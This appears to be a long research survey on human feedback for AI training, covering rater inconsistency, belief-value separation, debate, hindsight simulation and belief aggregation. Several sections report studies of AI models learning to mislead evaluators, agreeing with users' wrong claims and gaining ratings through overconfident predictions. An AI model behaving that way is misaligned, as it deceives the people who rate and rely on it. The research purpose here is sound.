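*Althea* (2026) found no relationship between party leaning and accuracy among people who judged claims without AI help (p = 0.60). This is compatible with partisan disagreement, since two camps can make the same number of mistakes in opposite directions. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also found no detectable effect of crowd workers' politics on their errors (p = 0.23), and workers didn't favour statements from parties close to their own views. The lack of favouritism counts against wishful thinking, although some of the parties may have been unfamiliar to the workers.

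These experiments concern news and public claims. Forecasts of what would follow from an AI system's advice are harder to check, and people have more room for wishful thinking when nobody can yet show that they are wrong. The correlation could therefore be stronger for such forecasts, but no one seems to have measured it.

### Raters without a settled view

Some differences between ratings reflect neither beliefs nor values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, and in 240 of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

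In 44 of the PRISM cases the two items were identical. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. They classified only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In the most striking example Ghafouri and colleagues take from PluriHarms, a rater scored one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm, and a second request, for the same thing in more technical language, at 0. They treat this as sensitivity to wording, but the rater may not have understood that the second request was dangerous. In that case, the rater's values would have been stable, and the 0 would reflect a false belief about reactors.

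Such inconsistency can change collective verdicts. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave requests harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters' verdicts weren't necessarily better informed, since a person can be consistently mistaken.

Raters can also differ over what a question means. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if we mean the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if we mean the formation of Malaysia, so two raters can disagree about the better response without either being wrong about history. The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts, each with three responses. Three participants judged each prompt, and each could accept any number of responses. For 79% of the prompts, a majority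 accepted more than one response.

This figure is weaker evidence of coexisting viewpoints than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If three people each accepted a response at random with probability 0.65, it would win a majority 72% of the time, and at least two of three such responses would do so about 80% of the time. So the figure alone shows only that participants accepted most responses. The short reasons they wrote are better evidence, because some describe a coherent local or practical point of view.

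### Answers that agree with the user

Researchers have long suspected that human feedback teaches AI systems to agree with people who are wrong. The newest study of this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three public datasets of comparisons. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with a claim the user had made and judged whether the claim was valid. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

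The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable of the two responses was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

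On factual questions, the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was right, as we would expect if people mainly wanted the truth. The most notable exception was on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. Voters there strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. It is hard to tell whether they had mistaken beliefs about their situation or simply liked hearing that they were right.

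In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. A worker who picked the agreeable answer may have been guessing what the user would like without sharing the user's belief. The Chatbot Arena figures are better evidence about raters' own views because users there vote on responses to their own requests, although a vote could still reflect a wish for approval rather than a belief.

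The best-known earlier result comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF with 23 features, then used the features to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. In a separate test, people usually, but not always, preferred a response that corrected a mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, but showed that much of it arises where agreement is appropriate.

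### Confident and persuasive errors

Raters who share a goal can still reward a false answer because it sounds right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

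Judgements of quality also affected judgements of fact. Some responses had been written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Crowd workers were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked these responses as less factual. A developer who asks raters only whether a response is true may therefore get an answer that partly reflects whether the raters liked it.

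Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since better answers may sound more confident. They also found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Either raters overlooked the errors or they noticed them and didn't much mind. The researchers collected error labels and overall scores from different people, so their data don't show which.

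Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to isolating belief by paying people for correct verdicts. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, then gave 45 evaluators three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts.

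| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained on the story questions, evaluators accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% before. Evaluators earned more for a correct verdict, so the natural explanation is that the trained models' outputs gave them false beliefs.

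In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training on the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only this one setting and didn't repeat the human part of the study. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but this is poor evidence of how often normal training has that effect. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible.

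### Whether any dataset records beliefs and values separately

None of these studies recorded both how likely each rater thought the disputed fact was to be true and how much that rater valued each outcome. Researchers would need both to find out how often raters agree for opposite reasons.

| Study | What each person recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dandekar and colleagues | Choices between clips and a comment on the car's skills | A probability of error, and the value placed on time and safety |
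| HealthBench | Whether a response met a criterion | The assumptions and priorities behind the mark |
| Li and Bakker | Helpfulness, with optional tags such as good sources | Whether the rater believed the note |
| *Hidden Consensus* | Acceptability, with written reasons | Probabilities and strength of preference |
| Hosking and colleagues | Either error labels or an overall score | Both from the same person |
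| Wen and colleagues | Confidence that an answer was correct | Personal values, which the payments replaced |

Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures they collected as the missing probabilities. For programs, they paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an undecided answer earned $2. Someone who was 60% sure would expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Under this scheme, raters always expect to earn the most by claiming certainty in whichever verdict seems more likely.

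Written reasons offer another way to study how raters' factual beliefs affect their feedback. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares which omissions AI judges and clinicians find in a medical answer, as well as whether they call it complete. Researchers could compare two human raters in the same way, but a list of omissions contains no probabilities or values.

No public dataset of feedback on AI responses appears to contain the two measurements, so nobody can currently say how common spurious unanimity is among raters. As with the zoning raters, agreement rates don't answer this. The HealthBench physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases, but they could have given the same marks for conflicting reasons.

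## Collecting judgements of fact and of value separately

No public dataset of AI feedback records both what raters expect and what they want, so a developer who needs to tell the two apart has to ask raters about each separately. The idea of separating them predates AI feedback. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) discusses a "science court", whose judges would rule on the factual side of disputes about technology. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) blamed the weak influence of science on social policy largely on a failure to use existing methods for handling uncertain evidence.

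Developers can separate the two kinds of judgement in several ways, which differ mainly in whose beliefs end up guiding the AI system.

### Checking the facts in each response

The smallest change to current practice is to ask raters whether a response is accurate as well as how much they like it, and to use sources or experts to correct their judgements of accuracy. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, describes a method that breaks a response into single statements, checks each against outside sources and turns the results into rewards. Developers can also sort the feedback they already have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI evaluator separates comments that point out a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing crucial information from those that express a personal preference, such as a wish for a shorter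 answer.

Automatic checks can beat unaided raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average rater and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, the raters' majority did better, with 71.3% correct to its 60.5%. Handing those sentences to the raters brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found.

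This design drops one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions, that the group must share any belief all its members hold. The loss seems small, because the developer should follow the official record even if every rater thinks that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president.

But a model trained on a fact check also learns from the check's mistakes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several methods that reward true statements. One gave higher rewards to answers with more "filler" claims, and another rewarded brevity. A third looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it didn't work for ordinary questions, which have no title.

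Checking statements also doesn't separate beliefs from values when a response gives advice. Suppose both zoning responses describe the rule correctly, so they score equally for accuracy. The choice then depends on how much the raters like each response, and both raters still like response a better by 0.8, because each judges it by what they expect the rule to do. Weighing accuracy against liking is also a value judgement. In an example from *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), someone asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. The part of the model trained for helpfulness speculates about the player's future, while the part trained for honesty keeps to the source text. The developer decides how much speculation to allow by choosing the weights given to helpfulness and honesty.

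### Averaging forecasts and values of outcomes

To separate the zoning raters' forecasts from their wishes, the developer has to ask about outcomes instead of responses. It can ask how likely the rule is to cut building, and separately how much better or worse a town with less building would be than one with more. *Utility Engineering* (2025) described two possible states of the world to language models and required them to choose one. It presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each option. The same format could work for people.

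If the raters answer honestly, the developer who averages each kind of answer again recommends b by a margin of 0.1, although both raters prefer a. Pooling the forecasts geometrically widens the margin to 0.16. By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, any formula that avoids such overrides must have a belief dictator, so the design gives up the Pareto principle.

Collecting the judgements separately lets the developer learn that the raters agree for opposite reasons and decide whether their agreement deserves respect, perhaps giving it more weight if they live in the town.

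The answers about values may be unreliable, however. Someone who has never thought about the amount of building in their town may invent a number when asked for one, and a source cannot correct that number as it could a false forecast. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes adding diagnostic questions to datasets to find out which raters have a stable preference.

### Taking the forecast from the AI system

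The developer could instead learn only the raters' values and let the AI system supply the forecast. Marklund and Van Roy developed their model of choices between clips for this purpose. Their model recovers someone's goals even if that person judges each clip only by what it contains, whereas a model that assumes people never think ahead generally gets their goals wrong when they do.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar division to study how language models play games with a partner. Its framework describes separately how a player values outcomes and what the partner is likely to do. A player with the same preferences may therefore value an action differently if the assumptions about the partner change.

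A market can also supply the forecast. Under *futarchy*, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, a group votes on its goals and uses prediction markets to choose policies to achieve them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a policy raises trading above a target by a set date, and nothing otherwise. The contract's price serves as the forecast.

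Let q be the probability that the chosen source assigns to E, the event that the rule cuts building. With the raters' average values, the gain from a over b is 0.5 − q, so the system recommends b whenever q is above one half, although both raters prefer a. If the source agrees with rater 1 that q is 0.9, the system recommends b by a margin of 0.4, which is wider than when the developer averaged the forecasts.

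If q is below one half, the system recommends a, but it will override the raters on other choices. Suppose q is 0.2, and consider two other responses. Response c leads to more building if E is true and to the expensive lawsuit if it isn't. Response d has a 25% chance of leading to more building and otherwise leads to the lawsuit. Both raters value the lawsuit at −1 and more building at 0.

| | Probability of E | Expected value of c | Expected value of d |
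|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.75 |
| AI system | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.75 |

Both raters prefer c, but the system recommends d. The argument that Gilboa and colleagues made against the duel doesn't justify this override. The raters want the same thing and both think c is more likely to provide it, so their agreement isn't accidental. Recommending d is justified only if the system knows more about the rule than they do. Its advice leaves both raters better off if the true chance of E is below 25%, and worse off if it is higher.

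The system also repeats its mistakes in every conversation. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 but the system uses 0.2. It will recommend a to every town that asks the same question, with an average loss of 0.4 by the raters' values. A developer who averaged the two raters' forecasts would have recommended b.

### Showing raters the consequences

Raters don't need to forecast the consequences of advice if they can see them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who judges advice straight after a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and that an AI system can earn a better rating by making that prediction too optimistic. Their remedy is *hindsight simulation*, in which a real or simulated user acts on the advice, a separate prediction step generates the outcome, and the evaluator judges the advice after seeing that outcome. The predicted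 outcomes may still be wrong, but the system can't bias them by sounding optimistic, because the prediction step doesn't use the conversation.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants, restaurant guides and course advisers in this way. A larger language model simulated both the user and the world, so no people took part in the training. The researchers then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored each decision 0 if the participant bought nothing, −1 if the product was unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price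 paid.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People at first rated the two assistants similarly, although one gave advice that most participants came to regret. The researchers assigned the requirements, so the difference can't come from people wanting different things. This is good evidence that false expectations can spoil feedback and that seeing outcomes can correct it. But the outcomes were easy to simulate, since the researchers already knew which televisions had 8K resolution.

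With the zoning rule, the simulator has to forecast E. If building falls in a share q of its runs, the average gain from a is 0.5 − q, the same as when the system supplied the forecast directly. The raters' own forecasts no longer matter, so this design also gives up the Pareto principle for uncertain acts and keeps it only for outcomes. A practical advantage is that raters judge concrete events instead of putting numbers on abstract ones. The developer must show both responses in the same simulated state, because a when E is true leads to the same town as b when E is false.

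Using real outcomes would remove the need for a simulator, but the effects of a zoning rule can take years to appear. If the raters care about building only because of its effect on rents, a simulation that stops at the amount of building still leaves them to forecast rents themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs further work for processes with many stages.

### Letting raters share evidence first

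Developers can also try to remove the disagreement about facts before anyone judges. If raters see the same evidence and reach the same belief, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the developer gives up none of its premises. Suppose the zoning raters both settle on 0.6. Rater 1 still prefers a, by 0.2, but rater 2 now prefers b, by 0.4, and the developer can see that they disagree about what the town should be like. The average is still −0.1, but a developer who recommends b no longer overrides a unanimous preference.

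Debate experiments test whether evidence can bring people closer to the truth. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong.

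| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

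In the COVID-19 study, debate helped sceptics and mainstream participants about equally, and their final accuracy was 69.0% and 71.1%. Each question had two answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and participants in Carro and colleagues' study did only slightly better than that after a debate. So developers who use debate will still face raters who disagree.

The votes weighted by confidence did best, which suggests that developers lose useful information when they record only which answer a rater chose. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, as groups of participants were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after it.

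One-sided evidence can mislead people. When the single adviser in the COVID-19 study argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them kept it. Jain and colleagues similarly found that raters relied too much on their fact-checking assistant when it displayed its verdict and confidence, but judged more carefully when it showed only search results and quotations. That benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

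Developers who replace human raters with AI judges can't assume that debate will make the judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Whether an expert is a belief dictator

A developer who defers on facts to a surveyor, a fact-checker or the AI system itself may seem to have made that source the belief dictator in Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem. Brandl treats a ban on belief dictators as a mild requirement that any reasonable rule should meet.

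Deference can still violate unanimity, because a developer who copied only rater 1's forecast would sometimes reject an option that both raters prefer. Deference therefore has to be justified on other grounds.

The defence of deferring to one person on the facts is that everyone's values can still count. Arrow's dictator is objectionable because nobody else's interests count, but the residents of a town still have a say over what it should be like when a surveyor estimates what a rule will do. The theorem's dictator keeps the position whatever happens, because the group's belief can depend only on its members' beliefs and not on their records, whereas a sensible developer defers to the surveyor because past forecasts came true, and stops when they no longer do. There is no similar reason to defer on values, since nothing the town could learn about the rule would show that it ought to want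 less building.

A rival view is that a large enough crowd doesn't need experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the argument that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. This holds only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The paper points out that supporters of the argument would have to show that such conditions hold for AI alignment. The fact-checking experiment suggests that they may not. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time, independently and on equally difficult sentences, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, more often than the AI fact-checker. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, so the raters probably tended to go wrong on the same sentences.

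The case against deference is strongest when nobody can check the expert. Anyone can look up who is president of South Africa, but a town can't directly compare what happens under the zoning rule with what would have happened without it, so it may never get a clear test of a surveyor's forecast. Two equally qualified surveyors may disagree, and whoever chooses the surveyor then largely chooses the forecast.

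Experts' values can also influence their conclusions. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* notes that recent work on expertise has concentrated on trust. But even a trustworthy expert has to decide how much evidence is enough to announce that a rule reduces construction, and that depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Asking experts for a probability instead of a verdict leaves more of that decision to the people affected, though experts still choose what to study and which data to trust.

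### Raters who misreport their beliefs

Once raters know a developer will average their forecasts, they have a reason to exaggerate. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies people who share a goal and know each other's beliefs but still disagree about the odds. The group divides its money between two investments, each of which pays in a different state of the world, according to the average of the members' reported probabilities. Each person wants that average to match their own belief, so each exaggerates to move it closer.

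If the two people's true beliefs are 0.9 and 0.3, they end up reporting 1 and 0, and the group uses 0.5 instead of 0.6. For n people and two states, Chambers and colleagues prove that the group's probability is the median of the n true beliefs and the numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. In the earlier example, three of the five raters gave a claim a probability of 0.6, and two better-informed raters gave it 0.05. If they played this game, the three uncertain raters would report 1, the two informed raters couldn't go lower than 0, and the group's probability would be 0.6, although the average of their true beliefs is 0.38. So exaggeration would bring back the error that asking for probabilities was meant to correct.

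The zoning raters have a further motive to misreport, because they can see that the developer is about to recommend b, which neither wants. Rater 2 could report a probability of 0 for E, which would lower the average probability to 0.45. Rater 1 could claim to value less building at 3 instead of 1, which would raise the average value to 0.5. The table shows the developer's gain from a over b.

| | Rater 2 honestly reports 0.3 | Rater 2 reports 0 |
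|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 honestly reports 1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Rater 1 reports 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Either lie alone gets both raters what they want, but if both lie, the developer recommends b again.

It is hard to design a rule that removes the temptation to lie. Chambers and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Bahel and Sprumont about rules that choose an act from people's reported beliefs and values. If such a rule respects unanimity and nobody can ever gain by lying, then in each state of the world a single person dictates the outcome.

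Payments can encourage honest forecasts when someone will eventually check them. Suppose a developer pays each rater $10 × (1 − (r − x)²), where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if E turns out to be true and 0 if not. A rater expects to earn the most by being honest, and rater 2 would expect to lose 90 cents by reporting 0 instead of 0.3. Someone who cares about the town might gladly accept that loss. No such payment can reward honesty about values, since no later event reveals the right answer. If the developer takes the forecast from the AI system, raters no longer have a reason to lie about facts, but rater 1 can still exaggerate how much less building matters.

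### Contested topics and overruled raters

All these designs need someone to decide which questions are factual. The 1981 chapter on separating disputes imagines a science court where an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful and a proponent denies it. The judges can examine what the juice does to the body, but whether a small effect counts as "harmful" is partly a matter of values. The chapter adds that the absence of an effect is hard to demonstrate, so the verdict may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

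The same difficulty arises when sorting user feedback, where a complaint counts as more than a preference if it concerns a safety problem or missing crucial information. Someone who wants the town to grow and someone who wants it quiet will disagree about which facts an answer about zoning must include. Futarchy also requires someone to choose the measurable target before the market opens, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* warns that a few people might determine the values built into that choice.

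Raters may also resent a system that asks for their views and then recommends what none of them wanted. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) compares this kind of problem to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. The argument applies most clearly to values, since voting for a false forecast doesn't give it authority. But residents may still reasonably expect to hear why the system rejected their forecasts.

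The developer can show the raters the system's forecast and ask them to choose again. If both zoning raters accept the forecast, they no longer both choose a. If they reject it, the developer can ask what they know about the town that the forecast leaves out.
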